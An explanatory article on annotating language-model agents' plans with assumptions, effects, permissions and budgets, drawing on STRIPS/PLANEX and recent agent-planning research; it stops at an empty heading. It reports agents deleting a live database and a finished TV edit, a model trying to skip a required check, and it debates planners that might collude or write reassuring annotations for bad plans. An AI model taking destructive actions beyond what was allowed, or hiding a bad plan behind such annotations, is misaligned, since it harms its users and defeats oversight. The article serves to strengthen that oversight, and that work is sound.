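# Annotating AI plans with assumptions, expected effects, permissions and budgets

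## What does an annotated plan say, and why ask for one?

A plan is a set of steps, with some order among them, meant to reach a goal. A plan annotation is a statement attached to a plan or to one of its steps. It records what the planner takes to be true, what a step should change, which permissions it needs, or how much money, time or computing it will use. The practice is older than today's AI. Robot planners of the early 1970s stored each plan with sets of conditions, called kernels, that had to hold at given points for the rest of the plan to succeed. Programmers, security engineers and project managers also record similar information in their own ways.

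Language-model agents have given the practice a new use. A language model on its own only produces text, but an agent pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools, so it can query a database, edit a file, rent a server or delete data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. The developer could probably have corrected the mistake in seconds if the agent had first written down its assumption that this was the test database.

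There are four kinds of annotation:

- An **assumption** is something the plan takes to be true of the world, whether or not any step tests it. A precondition is narrower: it must hold before one particular step can run.
- An **expected effect** is the change a step should make.
- A **permission** annotation names the data and operations the plan asks to use. A list of these, declared in advance, is a permission manifest.
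- A **resource budget** gives the money, time or computing the plan will take.

Some recent designs for agent software build much of this into the definition of a plan. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference design for systems made of many agents, requires every step to declare the capabilities it needs, its inputs and outputs, and its expected side effects. The plan authorises nothing by itself and can be executed only after separate decisions about policy and authority. The system records what happened separately from what the planner proposed, so that someone can compare the two.

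### Moving a shop's customer records

Suppose a small online shop wants to move its customer records to a new database and gives the job to an agent. The agent proposes three steps: export the records, load them into the new database, and switch the shop's application to it. An owner who reads only those steps will find little to object to, but annotations give the owner more information for judging the plan.

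| Kind | Annotation | How far anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | A backup of the old database exists. Disk space suffices. The new database is reachable. The old database stays frozen, so no record changes during the move. | Before the run, and in some cases only in part |
| Expected effect | After loading, the new database holds 48,200 customer records, as many as the old one. | After the loading step, by counting |
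| Permissions | Read access to the old database, write access to the new one. | The databases can enforce them |
| Resource budget | 40 minutes and 15 dollars. | A system outside the agent can enforce it, if someone sets it as a limit |

The owner should notice two problems. Customers change their addresses at all hours, so the old database will keep changing unless someone freezes it. Switching the application over also requires changing its settings, which neither permission covers, so either the list is missing an item or a person will have to do the switching. Both problems are easier to fix before the run than in the middle of it.

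### What checking takes

Permissions are the easiest annotations to hold an agent to, because something other than the agent can enforce them. If the shop issues a login that can only read the old database, a command to delete records fails, whether the agent issued it deliberately or by mistake. *Soteria* (2026), a system that formally verifies an agent's plan and then enforces it during the run, restricts tools in the same way. In one recorded run on a cancellation task, the language model tried to skip a required check. *Soteria* blocked the call because the tool was not permitted at that point in the plan, and returned the available actions. The model then corrected itself.

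Not every design includes that enforcement, though. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) has one agent plan and another execute, and gives the executor a list of the data it may use. The list is only guidance, and no program stops the executor from departing from a correct plan, partly because a plan drawn up in advance may miss details. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for whole plans, comparing agents that declare a plan and then act freely with agents whose declared plan determines the order of execution. If the shop's agent declares "read access only" but holds an administrator's login, the declaration doesn't restrict what the agent can do, and the old database is as exposed as before.

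A permission list also depends on which plan the agent has already picked. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that this plan may need every permission on the list even when a different plan would do the job with less access. Let Π<sub>q</sub>(g) be the candidate plans that reach goal g at an acceptable quality q, A(π) the permissions that plan π requires, and G the permissions the user has already granted. The planner should look first for a plan in Π<sub>q</sub>(g) whose A(π) falls within G, and ask the user separately for any permissions outside G. In the shop's case, an agent could load last night's backup file without touching the live database. The backup would lack any changes customers made today, so the owner has to decide whether that meets the acceptable quality q.

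Expected effects work differently because they can be checked only after the step has run. *Soteria* tests the postcondition, the software engineer's term for an expected effect, after executing the tool. A failed test halts the whole run, but the call has already happened. The timing of the check therefore matters a lot. If someone counts the records between loading and switching and finds a shortfall, the shop has to try again, but its customers are still using the old database. If the shortfall is discovered after the switch, customers will be unable to find their accounts. A count is also a fairly weak test, because 48,200 records with the postcodes in the telephone column would pass it.

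*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026) adds checks before and after calls. Before a call, the software running the agent checks the action's preconditions, the form of its arguments, the source of their values, and the application's authorisation rules. After a call that should complete a piece of work, it applies fixed tests and has a language model review the record of what happened. After a rejection, the system searches for another plan.

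Of the four annotations, assumptions vary most in how easily they can be checked. Testing whether the new database is reachable takes a second, though the answer may be out of date ten minutes later. Checking disk space is nearly as simple, as long as someone knows how much room the loaded records will need and nothing else fills the disk in the meantime. It is harder to check that nobody changes the old database during the move, because comparing record counts before and after would reveal a new customer but not an edited address. It would be better to lock the old database against changes for 40 minutes than to rely on that assumption, but someone with more permissions than the agent would have to do it.

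A program can confirm that a backup file exists, which is probably what most people would check. But the owner wants to know whether the shop could be restored from it, and only a trial restore comes close to answering that. In the case Antipov reported, there were backups, so the statement "a backup exists" would have been true.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) describes agents' workflows in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and attaches conditions to them. Of the 1,460 conditions, a formal check or an outside tool could settle 1,302 (89%), such as whether the agent had written the specified content to the specified file. The other 158 needed a language model's judgement, for example on whether there was enough evidence that a program fix was comprehensive. The 89% is encouraging, but people writing conditions for a checking system probably favour ones it can check, and the count excludes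 conditions that nobody thought to write down.

### Estimates and caps

"40 minutes and 15 dollars" may be an estimate of what the agent predicts the move will use, or a cap that some system outside the planner enforces. If the move takes 55 minutes, a 40-minute estimate was wrong but the job still gets done, whereas a 40-minute cap would have stopped the agent, perhaps with two thirds of the records loaded.

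The estimate helps the owner decide whether the move is worth doing and whether this plan is better than another. The cap limits the damage if the agent gets stuck and keeps spending. The cap should be higher than the estimate, because otherwise every small overrun would make the job fail. It also matters when the cap stops the agent. Stopping with the new database half loaded is harmless while the application still uses the old one, but stopping halfway through the switch may leave the application not working at all.

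*VReAct* (2026), a small pilot study of agents that answer questions by looking things up, shows how a tight cap on steps can hurt a plan. A budget of twelve steps, divided over four subtasks, left each with just enough to retrieve a document, read it and finish. An agent whose first search failed had no steps left to try a different one. Only one of the twelve runs that executed a plan gave a correct answer, compared with twelve of the fifteen that went ahead without one. The sample is tiny and the cap was not the only difference between the runs, but most of the failed runs with a plan ended at the first or second subtask, as would be expected if they ran short of steps.

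Many budgets in agent software are caps that aren't based on an estimate. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning*, for instance, limits how many states a search may explore, how many supporting actions the agent may add to a plan at once, and how many execution decisions it may take per turn. These limits stop a runaway process, but they wouldn't help the shop's owner estimate the bill.

### Drexler's open agency model

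Annotations are most useful when somebody other than the planner reads them. Eric Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* (2023) describes a way of organising AI systems that has such readers built in, because it gives planning and action to separate systems. Generative models propose a variety of plans, and other systems criticise and compare them. Most proposals are discarded. Humans choose a plan with the help of AI advisers, as Drexler put it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). Task-specific agents then carry it out in increments while independent monitors watch the results and prompt revisions. Drexler contrasts this with the "unitary agent", a picture common in AI safety, in which one system forms its plans internally, possibly in secret, and also carries them out.

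The plan has to exist outside the planner, because another component must read it and act on it. Drexler calls such plan descriptions "externalized and interpretable". He explains in a footnote on "interpretable" that the components that execute a plan must be able to interpret it as actions, while humans may be able to, "with caveats". He adds that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection."

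Apart from that footnote, the post contains almost nothing about annotation. In a forum comment Drexler went slightly further and wrote that evaluators should favour proposals accompanied by "clear explanations that stand up under scrutiny". He accepted that the models drafting and testing proposals might communicate in ways people cannot follow, as long as the proposal itself is clear. Budgets come up often in his writing, but as limits that someone else sets. A user may put a budget constraint into the planner's prompt, tasks have bounded time and money, and overseers track spending and milestones. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective, describes specialised systems working with "defined authority and resources". These are limits and permissions given to the systems, and Drexler does not ask the planner in any of these pieces to list its assumptions, predict the effect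 of each step or estimate its own costs.

The shop example shows why one might ask for an annotated plan. A script of database commands is a fully externalised plan, and the component that runs it can interpret every line, but the owner could read the whole script and still not know whether there is a backup.

### Does splitting the roles move the problem into the planner?

The main objection to Drexler's approach predates the open agency post and was aimed at his earlier proposal to build advanced AI as a collection of bounded services. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo argued that more powerful services are harder to make safe, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He worried in particular about the component that assigns work to the others. It would need to understand the world broadly and plan far ahead,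 and if it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them.

Nate Soares (2022) argued more bluntly that either the separate services fail to capture what makes intelligence powerful and are therefore irrelevant, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem, the problem of getting a capable AI system to pursue what people intend. Soares was replying to an imaginary Drexler and warned that he might be misrepresenting the real one. Still, the objection also applies to open agencies. The problem would most obviously reappear in the planner, because a planner that can design a factory can also write reassuring annotations for a bad plan.

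Drexler replied that Soares had conflated two arguments. Safety is supposed to come from the difficulty of collusion, not from keeping any component weak. Drexler's open agency post states that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and any role could go to an arbitrarily capable model. In the argument he reprinted in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, collusion is easy when the systems are few and similar, communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly, and can succeed without everyone joining in. It is fragile when they are numerous and diverse, have opposed objectives and narrow channels of communication, and when a single defector can expose the scheme. Drexler thinks designers will want the conditions that make collusion fragile anyway, since competing proposers and independent auditors also give better answers.

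This is a reasonable answer to the fear of a scheming planner if the critics differ from it. It helps less when the planner and critics share an honest mistake, such as taking the live database for the test copy. A developer also has to choose and pay for diversity. *PrivacyFlow* allows its planner and executor to come from different model families, but a developer can also use one model for both. If a single model writes, annotates and reviews the plan, the systems are as similar as they can be, which is one of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. Experiments are needed to show how reliable such self-written annotations are. Until then, the shop's owner would be wise to restore the backup once, on a spare machine, before the agent starts.

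## How did early robot planners check a plan while it ran?

STRIPS, a planning program from the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), produced annotations as it planned, whereas an agent that writes its plan in ordinary prose has to add them separately and can omit one or get one wrong. STRIPS made plans for Shakey, a battery-powered robot that moved between rooms, pushed boxes and took television pictures while a computer controlled it by radio. A push could leave a box short of its target, or a picture could give the wrong position. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described PLANEX, a second program that carried out the plans and checked before every step whether the rest of the plan could still work.

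### Action descriptions

Shakey's picture of its surroundings was a list of statements in formal logic, the world model. One statement might place the robot in room 1, and another might record that door 1 connects rooms 1 and 2. STRIPS also had a description of every action, made up of a name and three lists. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, gave one for pushing a box through a door:

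- **Preconditions** here are that the robot and the box are in the same room and that the door connects that room to the next.
- **Deletions** are statements that stop being true. The robot and the box are no longer in the first room.
- **Additions** are statements that become true. Both are now in the next room.

STRIPS searched for a plan by using the current model and an action's lists to compute the model that should follow. A theorem prover, a program that derives statements from other statements, then had to prove the next action's preconditions from that new model. By the time STRIPS had a complete plan, it had proved that every step could run and that the last one would finish the task, provided the model and the action descriptions were right.

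A typical model of Shakey's rooms held about 160 statements, but each of those proofs used only a handful. The saved proofs show which facts the plan relies on, so there is no need for a separate list of assumptions.

### Working out the kernels

PLANEX used the proofs to compute a kernel for each point in the plan. Fikes's rule works backwards from the goal. For a plan of n steps, the last kernel, K<sub>n+1</sub>, contains the statements that prove the task is done. For every earlier point,

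K<sub>i</sub> = P<sub>i</sub> ∪ (K<sub>i+1</sub> − A<sub>i</sub>),

where P<sub>i</sub> is the set of statements used to prove the preconditions of step i, and A<sub>i</sub> is the set of statements that step i adds. In words, the kernel before a step holds whatever that step needs, plus everything in the next kernel that the step doesn't itself supply. Deletions don't appear in the rule because they have already done their work. If a step had deleted something that a later step needed, and nothing had restored it, STRIPS could not have proved the later step's preconditions.

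Here is the calculation for the shop's database move, read from the bottom row upwards:

| Step | Preconditions | Additions | Kernel before the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Export | Old database readable | Export file exists | K<sub>1</sub>: old database readable, new database reachable, disk space free, old database frozen, settings writable |
| 2. Load | Export file exists, new database reachable, disk space free | New database holds 48,200 records | K<sub>2</sub>: export file exists, new database reachable, disk space free, old database frozen, settings writable |
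| 3. Switch | New database holds 48,200 records, old database frozen, settings writable | Application uses new database | K<sub>3</sub>: new database holds 48,200 records, old database frozen, settings writable |
| Goal | New database holds 48,200 records, application uses new database | | K<sub>4</sub>: the same two conditions |

Only the switch needs the old database to be frozen. Neither loading nor exporting freezes it, so the condition passes up the table unchanged into K<sub>1</sub>. A monitor therefore checks it from the start, and if customers are still editing their addresses, the move stops before the export. "Settings writable", which the agent's permission list had left out, also ends up in K<sub>1</sub>, as long as whoever described the switch remembered to include it.

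Watching everything from the start can also cause needless alarms. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* notes that a failed condition may be temporary. A traffic jam shouldn't change a driver's route if the driver won't reach that road for several hours. In the shop's case, the new database might be restarting when the export is due to begin, which makes K<sub>1</sub> false and triggers replanning, although the database would probably be back long before the loading step. The same paper adds that such schemes ignore the resources that monitoring uses.

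### What Fikes could guarantee

If kernel K<sub>i</sub> is true in the robot's surroundings and actions have the effects in their descriptions, steps i to n can all run and will complete the task. K<sub>i</sub> includes everything step i needs, so step i can run. Every statement in K<sub>i+1</sub> was either already in K<sub>i</sub> or is an effect of step i, so K<sub>i+1</sub> is true afterwards and the next step can run. The same reasoning applies to each later step until the robot reaches the goal.

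Either condition can fail. The kernel may be true in the robot's model but false in the world, or an action may not behave as described, as when a loading program drops every record with an accented name. PLANEX therefore checked again after each step.

Checks between steps can still miss changes made during a step. If somebody unfreezes the old database during loading and freezes it again before the switch, K<sub>3</sub> will be true, though a customer may have changed an address in between. The shop needs nothing to have changed since the export, which is a stronger condition than the database being frozen at the moment of checking.

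### The triangle table and the search from the end

The same statements turn up in several kernels, and proving each of them again was slow on the computers of the time. Fikes arranged them in a table instead, which Fikes, Hart and Nilsson called a triangle table. Each row belongs to a step and each column shows where the conditions for that step come from. For the database move it looks like this:

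| Needed by | True at the start | Added by export | Added by load | Added by switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export | Old database readable | | | |
| Load | New database reachable, disk space free | Export file exists | | |
| Switch | Old database frozen, settings writable | | New database holds 48,200 records | |
| Goal | | | New database holds 48,200 records | Application uses new database |

Every kernel is a rectangle in the lower left of this table. K<sub>2</sub>, for example, is the first two columns of conditions in the "Load" row and the rows below it. The layout saves work because one failed test can rule out several kernels. If the old database isn't frozen, K<sub>1</sub>, K<sub>2</sub> and K<sub>3</sub> are all false, and PLANEX doesn't need to test their other conditions.

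PLANEX started its search at the last kernel. If that kernel was true, the task was done. Otherwise it worked backwards to the first true kernel it found, K<sub>i</sub>, then ran step i and searched again. If no kernel was true, it called STRIPS for a new plan with each kernel as a possible goal, because a step or two is often enough to get the robot back onto its old plan.

This one procedure lets the executor skip steps, repeat them or ask for a new plan. Suppose the shop's agent crashes just after loading. When it restarts, K<sub>3</sub> is true, so it goes straight to the switch. If the export file is intact but the loading failed, K<sub>3</sub> is false and K<sub>2</sub> is true, so the agent repeats the load. The procedure also sometimes repaired bad plans. Fikes and colleagues mention that STRIPS occasionally planned an action followed by another that undid it, and that PLANEX would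 skip both.

They considered making a whole new plan after each step, which would avoid most of this machinery, but rejected this as too slow. In their experiments, STRIPS needed between two and twelve minutes to find plans of four to seven steps without help from earlier plans. Preparing the table, in a general form that the robot could reuse, took another one to two minutes, so annotating a plan was usually much faster than making a second one.

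Fikes and colleagues say the backwards search has "a rather optimistic bias", which is fine if the conditions are well chosen. Suppose the new database still holds 48,200 records from a trial a month ago. If the old database is frozen and the settings are writable, K<sub>3</sub> is true before the agent has done anything. PLANEX would skip the export and the loading, and customers would get last month's addresses. An executor that ran every step in order would not make this mistake.

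### A misplaced box, an unknown box and a closed door

Fikes traced the procedure through an "anticipated scenario", a worked example rather than the record of a run. The robot has to push three boxes together. Its model contains three errors: box 1 is in the wrong place (it is really next to box 2 already), box 5 is missing, and door 1 is open when the real door is closed. STRIPS makes a plan with six steps:

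1. Go to box 1.
2. Push box 1 to box 2.
3. Go through door 1 into room 2.
4. Go to box 3.
5. Push box 3 into room 1.
6. Push box 3 to box 2.

PLANEX can't prove from the model that boxes 1 and 2 are together, so only the first two kernels are still possible. The second also fails, because the robot isn't next to box 1. The robot sets off for box 1 and bumps into box 5. It backs away, takes a picture and adds the new box to the model. Nothing in the kernels has changed, so PLANEX runs step 1 again, with a route around the obstacle. The robot arrives where box 1 should be and touches nothing. Another picture gives the box's true position, next to box 2.

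The third kernel is now true in the model, so PLANEX skips the push in step 2 and sends the robot to door 1, where it discovers that the door is closed. No kernel is true in the corrected model, so STRIPS has to plan again. It finds a route through room 3 that brings the robot and box 3 into room 1, which makes the sixth kernel true. PLANEX then returns to the original plan and runs its last step.

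The kernel included "Door 1 is open" from the beginning, just as the shop's kernel includes "old database frozen", and PLANEX tested the door condition before each of the first three actions. The test passed every time because PLANEX compared the kernel with its model, which wrongly listed the closed door as open. Checking the kernel gives early warning only if new information about the condition reaches the model early.

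The robot handled the other two errors better, and PLANEX needed no special code for unknown or misplaced boxes. The routine that moved the robot took the pictures and corrected the model, so PLANEX only had to search the table again.

*Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprinted the description of a related experiment that SRI later carried out and filmed. Shakey's task was to block a doorway with a box, and the experimenters planned to put an unexpected box in front of a door on its route. Here the stored plan was generalised, with variables in place of particular doors and rooms, so PLANEX could fill in different ones and take the robot through another room without calling STRIPS.

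### Regression

Later researchers generalized the kernel calculation. Many of them used the situation calculus, a logical language in which the truth of a statement depends on the history of actions so far. De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski used it to define execution monitoring as observing discrepancies between the world and the robot's representation of it, and recovering from them.

The central operation is regression. Regressing a condition through an action gives a condition that holds before the action exactly when the original holds after it. *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2012) gives the example of a robot footballer that plans to turn and then drive the ball into the goal. Regressing "ball in goal" through the drive gives "have ball". Regressing "have ball" through the turn gives "distance to ball under 10 centimetres", because the robot's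 grippers are that long. If the ball rolls closer, the plan still works, so the robot can ignore the change. The robot needs another plan if the ball rolls 10 centimetres away.

Fritz and McIlraith trace this back to Shakey, whose triangle tables "annotate the plan with the regressed goal". Kernels are stricter than the regressed goal, though, because a precondition can often be proved in several ways and, as Nilsson pointed out, the table records only the proof that STRIPS found. Suppose the new database is reachable over either of two network links and the proof used the first. If only that link goes down, the kernel is false and PLANEX may replan unnecessarily. Full regression would give the condition "at least one link is up", which would still hold.

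Fritz and McIlraith also applied regression while the robot was still planning. Their planner attaches regressed preconditions, costs and estimates of remaining cost to every branch it considers, and indexes these entries by the facts they depend on. When a fact changes, the planner re-evaluates only the entries that depend on it. On one benchmark problem, this was on average about 34 times as fast as planning from scratch when no further search was needed, and about 11 times as fast when it was. But on one of the harder problems, when ten random changes occurred in the time it took to plan once, the method found an optimal plan within the time limit in at most 20% of runs.

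Planners often use axioms, rules that derive one fact from others, such as "the database is reachable if link A is up or link B is up". The monitor then has to determine which basic facts to watch, and full regression takes a lot of computation. *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms* (Little and Muise, July 2026) presents a method that starts from a state in which the step works and collects every basic fact that could bear on the derived one. It then tries dropping these facts one at a time and restores any whose removal breaks the derivation.

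The result is a plain list of facts that is enough for the rest of the plan to succeed. Such a list can't express "either link", so the method must pick one, much as STRIPS did. This seems a sensible tradeoff for a monitor that must run quickly, but it brings back the false alarms.

In the six test domains where the trimming worked, it left on average between 25% and 73% of the basic variables unwatched over a plan. A naive method that fixed every basic variable at the start left between 0.5% and 31% unwatched. The trimming doesn't work for conditions that require a derived fact to be false, because the monitor must rule out every way the fact could become true. The shop's "old database frozen" may well be such a condition, because it means that no account can write to the database, so someone has to watch all the accounts.

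Little and Muise then changed one variable at random during simulated runs and counted how often some part of the plan still applied. They conclude that it did about half the time across all domains. The rates they tabulate for one version of the method are mostly lower. These range from 0.25% to 72% on the smallest problem in each domain, and from 0.2% to 48% on the largest. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean the monitor failed, since some random changes make a plan unworkable. Still, I expect large plans to need replanning fairly often.

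### Watching the reasons for a choice

A kernel covers only the plan that the planner chose. The shop's agent might have preferred to copy records directly between the two databases, and chosen an export file only because they couldn't connect. If a connection becomes available, the kernels stay the same and the agent continues with the slower plan.

Veloso, Pollack and Cox (1998), in *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments*, built monitors from the reasons for the planner's decisions, including its reasons for rejecting alternatives. They also wanted to limit sensing, since a robot can't look at everything that might change. Dannenhauer and Cox later used the same idea to direct a system's perception towards changes that could affect its plans and goals. Fritz and McIlraith criticize the 1998 approach for treating optimality informally and not guaranteeing that the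 resulting plan is the best one.

### Comparing expected and actual effects

Besides using kernels to check what the remaining steps need, a planner can check whether the last action had its expected effects. Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, used such checks in an agent that can change its goals as well as its plans. The designer writes selected expected effects into each action's definition as name-value pairs. After the action, the agent compares them with the actual state and stores any mismatch alongside the current goal. It can then repair the plan, make a new plan, postpone the goal or form a new goal.

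Their test was a simulated boat that rescues people from island coasts, two at a time, while waves may knock passengers overboard. When the boat unloads at its base, it compares the people it believed were aboard with those it delivered. One version goes back to search if anyone is missing, and the other lacks that goal. With unlimited time, the version that searches again saved many more people once waves covered at least 10% of the map. With a limit of 1,000 time steps, the two did almost equally well, though the version that searches again did slightly better in the roughest water. The experiment therefore tests the response to a mismatch more than the check itself, and it suggests that noticing a problem helps little without time to act on it. The check also comes rather late, since passengers who fall in stay in the water at least until the boat reaches its base.

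In *Explanation-based Goal Monitors for Autonomous Agents*, Dannenhauer, Molineaux and Cox (2019) added a search for the cause of a mismatch. When an observation contradicts what their agent expected, the agent generates possible explanations. The cause matters for the shop too, because a shortfall of 300 records calls for a different response if the loading program failed than if 300 customers deleted their accounts.

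### What these checks miss

The shop's owner wanted to know whether a backup existed, but no kernel in the table includes this fact, because none of the three steps requires a backup and the goal doesn't include one. Nilsson considered it an important feature of PLANEX that it monitored only the facts relevant to the solution. This is right for a robot that would otherwise stop whenever someone moved a chair. But a backup matters only when the plan goes wrong, so it isn't needed to prove that the plan will succeed. To get the backup into the kernels, the owner has to think of it in advance and make it part of the goal or a precondition of the switch.

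PLANEX can miss side effects for a similar reason. The triangle table separates an action's important effects, the ones that later steps or the goal depend on, from all the others. If loading the records fills the disk and a later step needs disk space, the next check will catch the problem. But if loading sends a welcome message to all 48,200 customers, every kernel stays true and PLANEX reports success. Comparing expected with actual effects doesn't help much either, because the designer would have to list "no messages sent" among the effects to compare.

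Shakey's programmers handled one kind of perception error quite well. The model stored an estimate of the error in the robot's position, and the estimate grew with every movement. When the estimate passed a set tolerance, the robot photographed a landmark such as a doorjamb, worked out where it was and corrected the model. This works for errors that build up predictably, but somebody would have had to decide in advance that the robot should look at door 1 again.

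SIPE, a later planner, had its own monitoring system. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* assumes that this system receives new information as logical statements, which avoids the difficult work of producing them from sensor data. For the shop, that work means deciding which error messages, record counts and test queries are enough evidence to record "new database reachable" in the model, and how soon to test it again.

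## Do the same checks work for language-model agents?

In many language-model agents, a language model decides whether an error message or a screenshot means that the new database is reachable. A language model often writes the plan too, and it can include "load the records" without working out what that step depends on. STRIPS, by contrast, had to prove a step's preconditions before adding the step to the plan.

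A developer can ask the model to list the preconditions as well. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) does this for agents that carry out tasks on live websites. One version of the agent plans in the style of PDDL, a standard planning language that, like STRIPS, gives every action preconditions and effects. The model writes the steps first. A second prompt then tells it to add preconditions and effects, chosen so that no step runs before its preconditions hold. A model that follows this instruction will produce a consistent plan even if the preconditions and effects it lists don't match how the website works.

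### Taking preconditions from the tools

*Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* gets the preconditions from the tools instead. Tools for language models come with a list of the inputs they need. A fixed program, not the model handling the request, turns each tool into a planning action, with the required inputs as preconditions and the outputs as effects. For instance, a weather tool needs a date and a latitude, and a city-lookup tool supplies latitudes.

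Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris and Nice next Monday, and in Nice on Tuesday. The system works as follows:

1. A language model turns the request into goals, one for each result the user wants, which here means three forecasts. It doesn't plan the steps in between.
2. A search program looks for the shortest sequence of actions that reaches the goals. It finds five actions: one city lookup, one date conversion and three forecasts.
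3. A language model works through this plan. The planner tracks only whether some latitude is available, not which city it belongs to, so the plan has no separate lookup for Nice. The model proposes that lookup and a second date conversion, and the software accepts them only if the rest of the plan still works.
4. The model never types in a value itself. It points to the user's words or to an earlier tool response, and the software takes the value from there. The software then checks the preconditions and the application's authorisation rules before it makes the call.
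5. When a forecast arrives, a language model compares it with the request and answers "supported", "contradicted" or "unknown". Anything other than "supported" sends the system back to the search.

No check before the call tests whether the latitude belongs to the right city. If the user wanted a forecast for Nice and the call returns one for Paris, the review in step 5 should catch the mistake after one wasted call. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* concedes that for tools that change something, the review "cannot undo a wrongly targeted action".

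The database deletion that Antipov reported shows why this gap matters. The database existed, the agent's login allowed the deletion, and the agent could probably have cited a source for the database's name, so the preconditions would have held. An authorisation rule against deleting live databases could have stopped the command, but only if someone had written it and told the software which databases were live.

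The system beat a plain tool-calling agent on all four test suites and with all three language models, by 5 to 29 points. It gained most on simulated phone tasks where some tools work only in certain states. Sending a message, for example, requires mobile service. On these tasks, the open model gpt-oss-20b went from 62.8 to 98.4 out of 100. But the researchers had written these dependencies by hand, and the plain agent reached 79.6 when they gave it the same rules as notes, so roughly half of the gain came from having the rules.

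The review after the call contributed much less. Without it, scores fell by 1.6 to 2.7 points, and the drop was clearly more than chance on only one suite. The review may help more than these drops show, because a benchmark score doesn't count the bad results that a review stops, but nobody audited how often it accepted a wrong result. The whole system used 1.3 to 1.6 times as many tokens as the plain agent.

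### Agents that act without looking

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) examines how well language models respect preconditions when they have to keep track of them on their own. A text description gave the models the requirements of every action in plain English, such as that a server must have free space before it can take more traffic, and a hidden formal model checked each action.

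The 50 tasks ranged from stacking blocks to placing hospital patients, and ten had no solution. In 1,200 "offline" attempts, a model wrote a complete plan in advance. In 600 "online" attempts, an agent could either query the current state or act, and an action whose preconditions didn't hold ended the attempt. Working online should have been at least as easy, because an agent could read the description, write the same plan and carry it out.

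Working online turned out to be much harder. The best offline combination of model and prompt solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks, and the best online combination solved 16. Among the failures on solvable tasks, 89% of the offline plans contained an action whose preconditions didn't hold, and 84% of the online attempts ended on such an action. The online agents' one advantage was that they could query the state, but only 7.3% of their actions followed a fresh query, although their instructions advised them to query when unsure. In 58% of the attempts in which an agent acted at all, it never queried the state.

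The test inflates the online figure because it ends each attempt at the first violation, so the model can't recover or fail in some other way. The four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0) are also old, and none was trained in long reasoning. Current models would probably break fewer rules.

One agent had a critic, a second call to the same model that reviewed every action before it ran and could reject it. Violations still ended 66% of the agent's attempts on solvable tasks, compared with 67% without the critic. The critic saw the same history as the agent and couldn't query the state. Its rejections also used up the limited number of calls, so 15% of attempts ran out of calls, up from 0.6%, and the agent used 1.8 times as many tokens.

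Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend that a formal validator intercept bad actions instead. They didn't test whether agents would recover after a refusal. The model in the recorded *Soteria* run did recover, but that was a single run.

The models also rarely identified impossible tasks. They did so in 32 of 360 attempts, and most of the online attempts at impossible tasks ended with a forbidden action. By contrast, if the planner in *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* tries every reachable state without success, this proves that no sequence of calls that passes its checks can complete the request. The proof covers only the tools and outputs in the planner's catalogue, and the experiments didn't measure how often the planner produced one.

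### Failures that surface at the end

A precondition check can also work perfectly and still accept a bad plan. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a robot that slices raw chicken on a board, cooks the chicken, and then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every action is possible when the robot takes it. No later step requires a clean board, so a kernel wouldn't include that condition.

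Lu, Zhang and Zhang built a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, and had six models write plans for 100 recipes. Their program runs each plan and records an immediate failure whenever an action's preconditions don't hold, such as when the robot tries to slice a lemon without holding a knife. It also tracks conditions such as contamination, and after the last step it checks for latent failures, which didn't block any action but spoiled the result or left a hazard. The robot can still correct some of these, such as a stove left on, but others, such as bacteria in a salad, are irreversible.

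Between 66% and 99% of the plans had an immediate failure, depending on the model, and between 29% and 56% had a latent one. Even the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote only 17 plans without any failure. The more interesting comparison is between ways of using the same model, GPT-5.4:

| Method | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Irreversible failures per plan | Plans without failures |
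|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan in one go | 1.75 | 1.11 | 0.55 | 13% |
| Acting step by step with feedback (ReAct) | 0.06 | 1.98 | 0.76 | 10% |
| Whole plan, with each step's consequences predicted first | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 54% |

Feedback after every step almost eliminated immediate failures, the kind that precondition checks are meant to catch. But latent failures rose by nearly 80%, and slightly fewer plans were free of failures. Lu and colleagues explain that the feedback contains no sign of a latent failure, and that the extra actions an agent takes to get around a blocked step give it more chances to contaminate something.

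The method in the last row prompts the model to predict how each action will change the kitchen, look for broken preconditions or hazards, and revise the action if it finds any. Predicting the changes without looking for hazards cut immediate failures to 0.69 per plan but left latent ones at 1.13. Looking for hazards without tracking the changes cut latent failures to 0.55 but left immediate ones at 1.57. So an agent that writes down the expected effect of every step may still cause latent failures unless it is also prompted to check what else the step did.

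The prompt cost about 4% as much as step-by-step feedback. It helped weaker models less. Of Llama 3.3 70B's 100 plans, 43 still had latent failures, down from 52.

For the shop, postcodes loaded into the telephone column would be a latent failure, which somebody notices when the first parcels come back.

### Deciding whether a step worked

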